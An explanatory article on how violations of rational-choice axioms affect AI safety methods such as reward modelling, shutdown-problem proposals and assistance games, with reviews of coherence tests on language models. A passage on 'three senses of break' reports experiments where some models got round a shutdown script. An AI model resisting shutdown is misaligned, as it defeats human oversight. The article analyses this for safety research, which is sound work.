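# Which violations of rational-choice axioms break which AI safety methods

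## What are the rational-choice axioms, and which safety methods rely on them?

Rational choice theory studies what makes an agent's preferences consistent. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Each of the theory's central results shows that if an agent's preferences obey a short list of rules, called axioms, then a single scale of numbers can summarise those preferences, and the agent's choices follow from the numbers.

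Many AI safety methods, including ones for making an AI system do what people want and for keeping it easy to switch off, assume an agent whose preferences obey the axioms and then prove or compute something about that agent. Real people often violate the axioms, and AI systems can too. How much a violation matters depends on the axiom, the method, and whether the violator is the AI system or the person it learns from.

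### The four axioms

The rational-choice axioms constrain an agent's preference relation, which records which options the agent ranks at least as high as which others. If an agent ranks A at least as high as B, it is indifferent between them when it also ranks B at least as high as A, and otherwise it prefers A. Options can be sure things or lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in 1944, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an everyday example of violating each.

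Transitivity requires that if an agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. For example, a coffee drinker might be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, so she ranks one lump above two and two above three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes sweet coffee, so she ranks three above one, which completes a cycle and violates transitivity.

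Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may do neither, because the fruits are good in such different ways that she cannot compare them. If she were indifferent, adding a small coin to the apple would make her prefer the apple and coin to the orange. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved. Many philosophers think this is not irrational, since rationality constrains the judgments a person has but need not require her to have one about everything.

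Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she risks getting nothing either way and might as well go for the bigger prize. Each preference sounds sensible, but the second pair is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing. The mixing turns the sure $1 million into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the one-in-two chance of $3 million into a one-in-three chance. She violates independence because her ranking reverses after the mixing.

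Continuity rules out infinite stakes, so any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. Formally, if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept even a tiny chance of sudden death to get the second. Many people say they feel this way about death and small rewards, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people will accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

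### What the axioms deliver

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, an assignment of a number u to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

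The encyclopedia uses three holidays to show where the numbers come from. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff is assigned the value 1 and Amsterdam 0. Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that she would consider exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once those two values are set, her preferences determine the rest.

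The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that violates even one axiom has no such function. An agent that violates only independence or continuity still ranks a finite list of options from worst to best, because such a ranking requires only transitivity and completeness. An agent whose preferences contain a cycle or a preferential gap lacks even that ranking. An agent can also satisfy all four axioms and still want terrible things.

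The traditional argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The coffee drinker is an easy victim. She starts with a one-lump cup, and then:

1. She swaps it for a three-lump cup, which she prefers.
2. She swaps that for a two-lump cup, which she prefers.
3. She pays a cent to swap that for a one-lump cup, which she prefers by more than a cent.
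4. She now has the cup she started with and a cent less, and would accept the first swap again.

This simple money pump fails against a drinker who foresees all the offers. The section on more capable systems covers whether subtler pumps would force AI systems to be coherent.

### Three requirements in the background

The theorem also relies on assumptions that are not among the four axioms. One is option-set independence, which means that the ranking of two options does not depend on which other options are available. A preference relation compares options two at a time, so it cannot represent a ranking that changes with the other options available. For example, a diner who orders chicken rather than fish, but switches to fish on hearing that there is also steak, has no single ranking of chicken and fish.

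Another requirement is description invariance, meaning that the same choice should get the same answer however it is described. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, remark that this is so basic that theorists tacitly assume it rather than state it as an axiom. They then show that people violate it. In one example, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read the same statistics as numbers of deaths. Radiation was markedly more popular among those who read about deaths, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients.

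Time consistency requires that an agent still prefer the plan it now judges best when the time comes to carry it out, unless it has learned something new. A man violates this if he sets his alarm for six to go running, then at six prefers to stay in bed, even though he knew exactly how he would feel. The four axioms don't rule this out, because they describe preferences at a single moment. Gustafsson's money pumps unfold over time, but he stipulates that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout.

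One can explain away almost any of these violations by describing the options more finely, for example by treating fish when steak is available as a different option from fish when it isn't. Gustafsson points out that with no limit on such redescription, every sequence of choices would count as rational and the axioms would rule out nothing. Anyone testing an agent for coherence therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between options are allowed to matter. For a language model, that includes deciding when two differently worded prompts pose the same choice.

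Option-set independence is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which writers shorten to "independence", also the name of the axiom about lotteries. The two axioms have little to do with each other. The diner violates option-set independence although no lottery is involved, while the woman with the million dollars may rank her lotteries the same way whatever else is on offer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists both among the assumptions of a single theorem about AI shutdown, one as "Menu-Independence" and the other in a weakened form under a different name. From here on, "independence" alone means the axiom about lotteries.

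### The safety methods, and whose coherence they need

Either an AI or the people it serves can violate an axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the assumption that people roughly maximise a utility function, which is a descriptive claim psychologists can check, from the assumption that AI systems should maximise expected utility, which is a design standard engineers can adopt or do without.

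Reward modelling relies on people's preferences being coherent. Developers ask people to compare AI outputs, then fit a reward model to their answers. The reward model is a function that gives each output one score, and developers train the AI to produce outputs that score highly.

This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, still assumes that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well. Both techniques allow for human error. The standard model of choice in this field, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that a person chooses option c proportional to exp(β × EU(c)). When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. The ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B is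 exp(β × [EU(A) − EU(B)]), which doesn't depend on the other options, so option-set independence is built into the formula.

The model therefore allows only for random errors around a single utility scale. This is a limitation because Tversky and Kahneman found departures from the axioms that were too systematic to be random error. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the approach to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer preferences from choices. Under that theory, completeness holds automatically, because a person who must choose always chooses something. A rater with a preferential gap between two answers still clicks on one of them, and no one could detect the gap from that click alone.

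Three other methods rely on the AI's coherence, and two of them address what the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls the shutdown problem. In Thorstad's summary, Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Utility indifference adds a compensating payoff so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing its shutdown button being pressed. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the designer adds 8 to the utility of shutting down. This calculation makes sense only if the AI has a utility function.

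A shutdown commitment is a policy, adopted in advance, of shutting down when told to. It works only if the AI still follows the policy when the order arrives, so the natural worry is that the AI might be time-inconsistent.

A myopic AI gives little or no weight to what happens after the current step or episode. An AI that doesn't care about next week has no reason to deceive its overseers today to gain an advantage then. This method also relies on the AI, whose disregard for the future has to stay as its designers intended, whatever discount function describes it.

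The remaining methods need both the AI and the human to be coherent. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest argument wins in equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. This requires debaters that consistently prefer winning and a judge who reaches the same verdict on the same arguments however they are phrased.

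In an assistance game, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and learns about them from her behaviour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to her, even when she wants to switch it off. This method assumes that her behaviour reveals her preferences, at least roughly, and that the AI uses expected utility to make decisions under uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of such a game, by attaching to each act an instruction to shut down or stay on. Safety researchers do not always want coherence, however. The paper's title lists incomplete preferences, which violate completeness, and non-Archimedean utilities, which violate continuity, as requirements for AI safety.

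### Three senses of "break"

When an axiom fails and a method relied on it, people say that the method breaks. They may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the proof no longer applies, because it covers only agents that satisfy certain axioms and this agent does not. Thornley's own theorem, for example, has an alarming conclusion. It makes six assumptions, including transitivity and option-set independence. Under these, an agent that prefers what it expects with its shutdown button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that objects to tampering falls outside the theorem and might well be safer for that reason.

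They may instead mean that what the method is supposed to compute doesn't exist. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model that matched her preferences would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which no three numbers can satisfy. The software will still fit scores without reporting an error. Suppose she makes each of these choices seven times in ten, over equally many comparisons of each pair. The best-fitting Boltzmann scores for A, B and C are then identical, so the reward model represents her three clear preferences as a three-way tie.

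Or they may mean that the AI starts to behave unsafely, for example by disabling its off switch or deceiving the people overseeing it. Testing this claim takes evidence of how systems behave. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got round the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. None of these experiments measured whether the models' preferences were transitive or complete, and the DeepMind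 result suggests that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown during a maths quiz is very different from resisting it when a catastrophe is at stake.

An AI whose preferences violate an axiom may still shut down every time anyone asks, but a proof that assumes the axiom no longer guarantees that it will. Unsafe behaviour can also occur when every assumption holds. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI assistant and a person who each have information the other lacks, and finds that even under idealised assumptions the assistant can have an incentive to avoid shutdown, because avoiding it sometimes maximises the payoff.

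## Which axioms do today's language models violate?

Researchers test a language model's coherence by giving it many choices and checking whether one set of preferences could have produced all the answers. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models rarely chose in cycles when the options were investments described by two numbers, but did so more often when the options were moral wrongs. Adding an irrelevant option shifted the odds between the others in every model tested for this. There is little evidence on independence, and the usual tests of completeness can't detect a preferential gap.

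### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation represents risk because it measures how much the return varies. The models had to answer with only A or B, without reasoning first.

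Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internals, so Buchanan and Foster read the exact probability of each letter directly. For the five commercial models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking the same question many times. They also asked each question with the portfolios in both orders and averaged the results, to cancel out any tendency to pick the first one.

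The paper tests transitivity on three portfolios at a time. Whenever a model favoured the first over the second and the second over the third, the paper checks whether it also favoured the first over the third. A model answering at random would pass half of these checks. Eleven of the twelve models passed between 95.7% and 100% of them. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, passed 85.7%. The paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score, but its table of results includes Haiku's 85.7%. Sampling error may explain some of Haiku's failures, since its probabilities are estimated from 25 answers per question. However, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 100% under the same procedure.

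These scores also depend somewhat on the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the question for the open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 fell from 98.6% to 89.0%.

Option-set independence came out much worse. Here they added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two, and measured how far the odds between the original two moved. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

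I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

which equals 1 when the odds do not move at all. The average scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta.

A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, which need not change what the model chooses. If a model favoured A over B by 1,500 to 1 and the extra portfolio cut this to 100 to 1, the model would still pick A almost every time. This change contradicts the Boltzmann formula, in which the odds between two options never depend on a third, but it doesn't reverse the ranking of A and B. The diner who switches from chicken to fish on hearing about the steak does reverse a ranking, and Buchanan and Foster's score doesn't show how often models do that.

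The score also penalizes decisive models, because extreme odds can change more. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of the smaller Llama model to follow the same utility function with increasing decisiveness. As decisiveness quadrupled, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Among the seven open-weight models, Gemma 4 was the most decisive and the smaller Llama the least, so the gap between their scores probably reflects decisiveness as well as coherence. But decisiveness can't fully explain the differences in score, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the second most decisive of all twelve models and still scored 0.802.

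### Why another study finds widespread violations

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that answered immediately often failed even basic requirements, while models that wrote out their reasoning first did consistently better. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews cites this study as evidence that language models widely violate the axioms, which he wants developers to use to evaluate and train AI systems.

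Their questions cover money, delays and moral dilemmas, and the model can answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". In one transitivity test, the model compares three acts in pairs: telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. In a continuity test, the model chooses between $20 for sure and a lottery that pays either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and a coherent model should switch to the lottery once and not switch back.

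Although this seems to contradict Buchanan and Foster's high scores, the two teams often measured different things under the same name:

| Axiom | Buchanan and Foster | Tak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Do choices among three portfolios form a cycle, after averaging over both orders? | Do choices among three options, some of them moral, form a cycle? |
| Completeness | How much probability falls on the letters A and B? | Does the answer stay the same when the options swap places? |
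| Continuity | Does a portfolio that improves step by step overtake a fixed one? | Does the model switch only once as the better prize becomes likelier? |
| Independence | Not tested | Does mixing in a third lottery reverse a preference? |
| Option-set independence | Does adding a worse portfolio change the odds? | Not tested |

The difference is clearest for completeness. When two options are close, many models tend to pick the one in a particular position. Several of the models Buchanan and Foster tested chose the same letter almost every time when offered two identical portfolios. Tak and colleagues count an answer that depends on the order as a violation of completeness. Buchanan and Foster record it separately and average it out before they test transitivity. The same tendency therefore lowers the scores in Tak and colleagues' paper but barely changes them in Buchanan and Foster's.

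The habit alone can produce a cycle. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If it is asked to choose between lying and telling the truth, then between telling the truth and staying silent, then between staying silent and lying, it appears to have cyclic preferences. If the last question lists lying first, the same model appears to rank the three acts consistently.

The tasks also help explain the disagreement. A portfolio is described by two numbers, and a model that scores portfolios by applying any fixed formula to those numbers will have transitive preferences, whereas no obvious formula compares a lie with a death. The choice of models probably explains less. Tak and colleagues mostly used small open models, but Buchanan and Foster also tested several, and both papers include the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

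In Tak and colleagues' test of independence, the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so that it starts with a clear preference. Each question then has a correct answer, and a model that reverses its choice has either made an arithmetic mistake or ignored the instruction. The test is badly suited to finding the more interesting violation, that of the woman who takes a sure $1 million but gambles once nothing is sure, because the instruction discourages the caution that causes it.

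Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. An agent that satisfies independence weights outcomes in proportion to their probability, so it values a 60% chance of a prize twice as much as a 30% chance. Tak and colleagues estimated how much weight a small Qwen 3 model gave to each stated probability, this time without telling it to maximise money. With reasoning switched on, the weights were nearly proportional to the probabilities, so this one model came close to satisfying independence for simple gambles.

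All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models scored perfectly on continuity, but these scores don't establish that the models satisfy the axiom. Andrews points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite set of options. A model that would refuse any chance of a catastrophe, however small, could still trade risk against return smoothly in every portfolio question.

Andrews also summarises *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

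### Telling noise from a cycle

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. A cycle in its answers might therefore reflect cyclic preferences or just noise. If a model had no preference among three options and chose between each pair at random, with equal odds, its answers would form a cycle one time in four.

Psychologists have faced this problem with people for decades. Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences* was the classic evidence that people choose in cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data and later studies in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They argued that a claim of intransitivity requires evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence was lacking.

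When an agent's answers vary, we can test for transitivity by working out which patterns of answers a transitive agent could produce and looking for patterns outside that set. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies three stochastic-choice models, each of which defines such a set. P(x,y) is the probability that the agent chooses x over y.

The weak utility model assumes that the agent has one fixed ranking and sometimes makes errors. It requires only that, for every pair, the agent picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time. The high certainty model raises that minimum to nine times in ten.

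The general random utility model assumes that the agent has several rankings, each of them transitive, and draws one at random whenever it chooses. A language model might behave like this if it switched between personas. For any three options, the choice probabilities must then satisfy

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

To see why, we can count each comparison in a single ranking as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is also above z, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two comparisons holds, the left side is at most 1. Its average over rankings is therefore also at most 1.

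Under this model, an agent's majority choices can form a cycle even though each ranking it uses is transitive. Suppose it draws the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often. It will then choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two times in three. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most the inequality allows, so any stronger version of this cycle breaks it. For the person who followed her cycle seven times in ten, whom the reward model scored as a three-way tie, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Neither occasional errors around one ranking nor a mixture of rankings can explain her choices.

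Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. The wrongs included a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike and a boy setting traps to kill stray cats. They violated seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being, which makes 21 pairs. Each model compared all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gives twelve sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from each model's first word of output, so there was no sampling error.

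A single ranking with errors fitted 36 of the 60 sets. That is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of choice among seven options are transitive. But the language models seldom applied a ranking firmly. The high certainty model fitted only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets, so at least 11 fitted neither a single ranking nor a mixture.

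Those sets are the best evidence so far of genuine cycles in language models' answers, though the cycles may have little to do with morality. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the reversal moved physical harm from worst to second least bad among the seven wrongs Grok ranked.

The 60% of sets that passed here and Buchanan and Foster's 96% or more are not directly comparable. Wasson and colleagues fail a whole set of 21 choices if any one of its 35 triples forms a cycle, while Buchanan and Foster score each triple separately. If every triple had an independent 98% chance of passing, a whole set would pass only about half the time. Triples in a set share comparisons, so they are not independent, but the two results are closer than they look.

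Averaging can also make models look more coherent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had transitive preferences and nearly identical moral rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Buchanan and Foster's correction for position also averages over the two orders, so some of the transitivity they found may come from the correction. Averaging can also turn two transitive patterns into a cycle. If P(x,y), P(y,z) and P(x,z) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one pattern and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in the other, the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45.

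*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reported more reassuring results. It tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with choice experiments designed for people. The models were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, which are the versions closest to the assistants people use.

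Some papers, such as *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), use "incoherence" to mean variation from one run to the next. This is different from intransitivity, because a model's choices can vary widely around a transitive ranking or form the same cycle in every run.

### What a forced choice hides

Most of the models in Buchanan and Foster's study scored above 0.99 for completeness. The score measures how reliably a model follows the instruction to answer "A" or "B", so a model could have a preferential gap between every pair of portfolios and still score 1. The larger Llama 3.1 model had the lowest score, 0.758, because about a quarter of its probability went to other words and symbols.

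Models almost always choose an option when the prompt requires one. Wasson and colleagues told the models they tested to reply with only a number. Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

Permitting the answer "Indifferent", as Tak and colleagues do, helps only a little, because a model with a preferential gap has no better answer to give. They print the reasoning of a Qwen 3 model choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The reasoning covers what the $100 could earn overnight, repeats several times that this is hard to settle without knowing the interest rate, and ends with "Indifferent". This reads more like a failure to compare the two sums than a judgment that they are exactly equal. Repeating the question with $106 in place of $105 would help distinguish the two, because an indifferent agent should take the $106, while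 an agent with a preferential gap might still have no preference.

A proper test would extend this idea, which is the same as adding a coin to the apple:

1. Find two options, A and B, between which the model has no steady favourite over many trials and in both orders.
2. Improve A slightly to make A+, and confirm that the model reliably picks A+ over A.
3. Offer A+ against B. If the model now reliably picks A+, it was close to indifferent before.
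4. If it still has no steady favourite, improve B slightly instead and offer that against A. A second split suggests a preferential gap.

For step 3, the Boltzmann formula predicts that the odds of A+ over B equal the odds of A+ over A multiplied by the odds of A over B. If the model picks A over B half the time and A+ over A 19 times in 20, it should also pick A+ over B 19 times in 20. If it does so only 11 times in 20, no single utility scale with a constant amount of noise fits its choices.

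A sceptic could reply that comparing unlike options is simply noisier. Buchanan and Foster's results for the open-weight models give this some support. Position alone decided 42% of choices between portfolios of equal estimated utility, 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both counts. A model might therefore reliably pick A+ over A just because that comparison is easy.

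Making the improvement larger in small steps would help distinguish noisy indifference from a preferential gap. A model that is indifferent but noisy should choose the improved option more often from the first small improvement, while for a model with a preferential gap, that share should stay flat over a range of improvements before it rises. None of these studies includes such a test, so their completeness scores don't show whether the models have any preferential gaps.

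## When can people's preferences not be turned into a reward model?

A reward model puts every answer on one scale, so no reward model can match preferences that form a cycle. Comparisons pooled from several raters can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. When raters have preferential gaps, or preferences that shift over time, a reward model can fit their choices and still be wrong about what they want.

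### How a cycle distorts the scores

Most developers fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β folded into the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Solving for that difference gives

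r(A) − r(B) = ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]

which is positive whenever A wins more than half the time.

To represent a cycle, A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. For the person who follows this cycle seven times in ten, each of these differences should be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. No scores can achieve that, so the software picks the ones that make her actual choices most probable. With these scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If she compared every pair equally often, each answer won 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, or half overall. Equal scores predict exactly that, so the three answers tie.

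The tie disappears if developers collect comparisons of some pairs more often than others. If they only ask her to compare A with B and B with C, the scores can fit her choices perfectly, with A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. A is then 1.69 above C, so the model predicts that she will choose A over C 84% of the time. If developers collect comparisons of A and C twice as often as those of the other two pairs, C gets the highest score.

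| Comparisons collected | Ranking by fitted score | Predicted chance that A beats C | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | A, B, C | 84% | 30% |
| All three pairs equally | Three-way tie | 50% | 30% |
| All three pairs, A–C twice as often | C, B, A | 42% | 30% |

The rater is the same in every row. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sensitivity to the choice of comparisons as a key limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

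Training can turn these small differences in score into near-certain behaviour. Developers train the AI to maximise its expected score minus a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting from the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. In the last row of the table, C scores only 0.16 higher than B, but if τ is 0.02, that difference multiplies the odds of C over B by about 3,000. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness because its training objective also uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

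### How consistent raters produce a cycle

Reward models usually pool comparisons from many people, and pooling can create a cycle, just as drawing at random from several rankings can. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each person's preferences are transitive.

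This cycle is slightly weaker than the 70% one, but it causes almost as large an error in a reward model. If developers collected only A–B and B–C comparisons from these three groups, the model would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but the true rate is 33%.

A single rater's preferences can also form a cycle if she judges answers on several criteria and picks whichever wins on most of them. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tested this rule on language models, using performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as the criteria. In 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test, applying the rule to some set of three measures ranked three models in a cycle. This was a lenient test, because a subject counted if it had even one cycle.

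Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, worked out when a reward model can exist. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score, by any margin. If no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

The absence of cycles is enough because repeatedly moving from any answer to one that beats it can never lead back to an earlier answer, so the process must stop at an answer that beats all the others. That answer gets the highest score, and the process repeats with the rest.

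Checking answers three at a time is also enough to tell whether there is a cycle. If a longer cycle begins with A beating B and B beating C, then either C beats A, which makes a cycle of three, or A beats C, and we can drop B to get a shorter cycle.

Cycles are uncommon among three answers. When Liu and colleagues divided a simulated population at random among the six possible rankings, about 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities. With more answers, cycles become almost inevitable. For n answers and at least three raters, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

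1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds if each rater's ranking is completely random. It also holds under the Luce model, where some answers tend to do better than others. Each answer i has a weight λᵢ, within fixed bounds. A rater's favourite is a random draw with probabilities proportional to the weights, her second favourite is a similar draw from the remaining answers, and so on.

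This theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks answer i above answer j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = ln λ. A reward model can therefore match the population's pairwise preferences exactly. The cycles arise when developers ask a limited number of people about many answers of similar quality. For any fixed set of answers with different weights, cycles become rare as developers recruit more raters. The theorem also applies when the only cycle is among answers that the AI would never give. The three equal groups are a more serious problem, because no amount of extra data removes their cycle.

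Some developers treat cycles as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that looks for cycles and near-ties in the data, then corrects or down-weights comparisons that contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible if the cycles come from rater carelessness. But in the three-group population the raters were not careless, and reversing any preference in the cycle would overrule two-thirds of them.

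The Bradley–Terry model can also depart from majority preference when there is no cycle. With equal data on every pair, it ranks answers by their total share of wins. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B has more total wins and gets the higher score. That may be the better outcome, since 40% of people think A is the worst answer and nobody thinks that of B. Either way, the fitting procedure determined the result, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that reward learning can act as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against each other.

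How developers collect the labels matters too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, the method favours an answer that beats all the others. An answer that wins all its comparisons has the most wins. However, one person's verdict then decides each pair in place of the majority's.

### Nash learning: replacing the score with a game

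One way to handle cycles is to replace scores with a preference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that takes two answers as input and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These probabilities need not be transitive.

They then train the AI as a player in a game. Two players each supply an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Formally, the AI looks for the policy π, meaning a probability for each answer, that achieves

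max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

where π′ is any rival policy. The solution is an equilibrium, and no rival beats it more than half the time.

For the 70% cycle, the equilibrium is to answer A, B and C a third of the time each. Against this mixture, a rival that always answers A ties with A, beats B 70% of the time and beats C 30% of the time, which averages (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. Rivals that always answer B or C also average 0.5, so no mixture of the three does better. An AI that always answered A would lose 70% of the time to a rival that always answered C. Voting theorists call such an equilibrium mixture a maximal lottery, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents Nash learning as the same idea applied to a language model's policy.

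Mixing is necessary only when no answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that if one answer does, always giving it is the only equilibrium, so a cycle among the other answers does no harm.

Munos and colleagues argue that equilibria reflect disagreement better than scores do. In their example, one group prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group chooses at random between all other pairs. If the first group is 30% of the population and the others are 35% each, a reward model gives A a slightly higher score than B or C, and the trained AI always answers A. If the first group grows to just over a third and the other two remain equal, the AI always answers B. At the original group sizes, the equilibrium gives A and B 35% each and C 30%, and these probabilities change gradually with the group sizes.

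A preference model is also less sensitive than a reward model to which pairs developers collect, at least with unlimited data, but it still needs data on the pairs that matter. If nobody compared A with C, the model has to predict from the text of the two answers how often people would prefer one to the other, and that prediction could be as wrong as the Bradley–Terry model's 84%.

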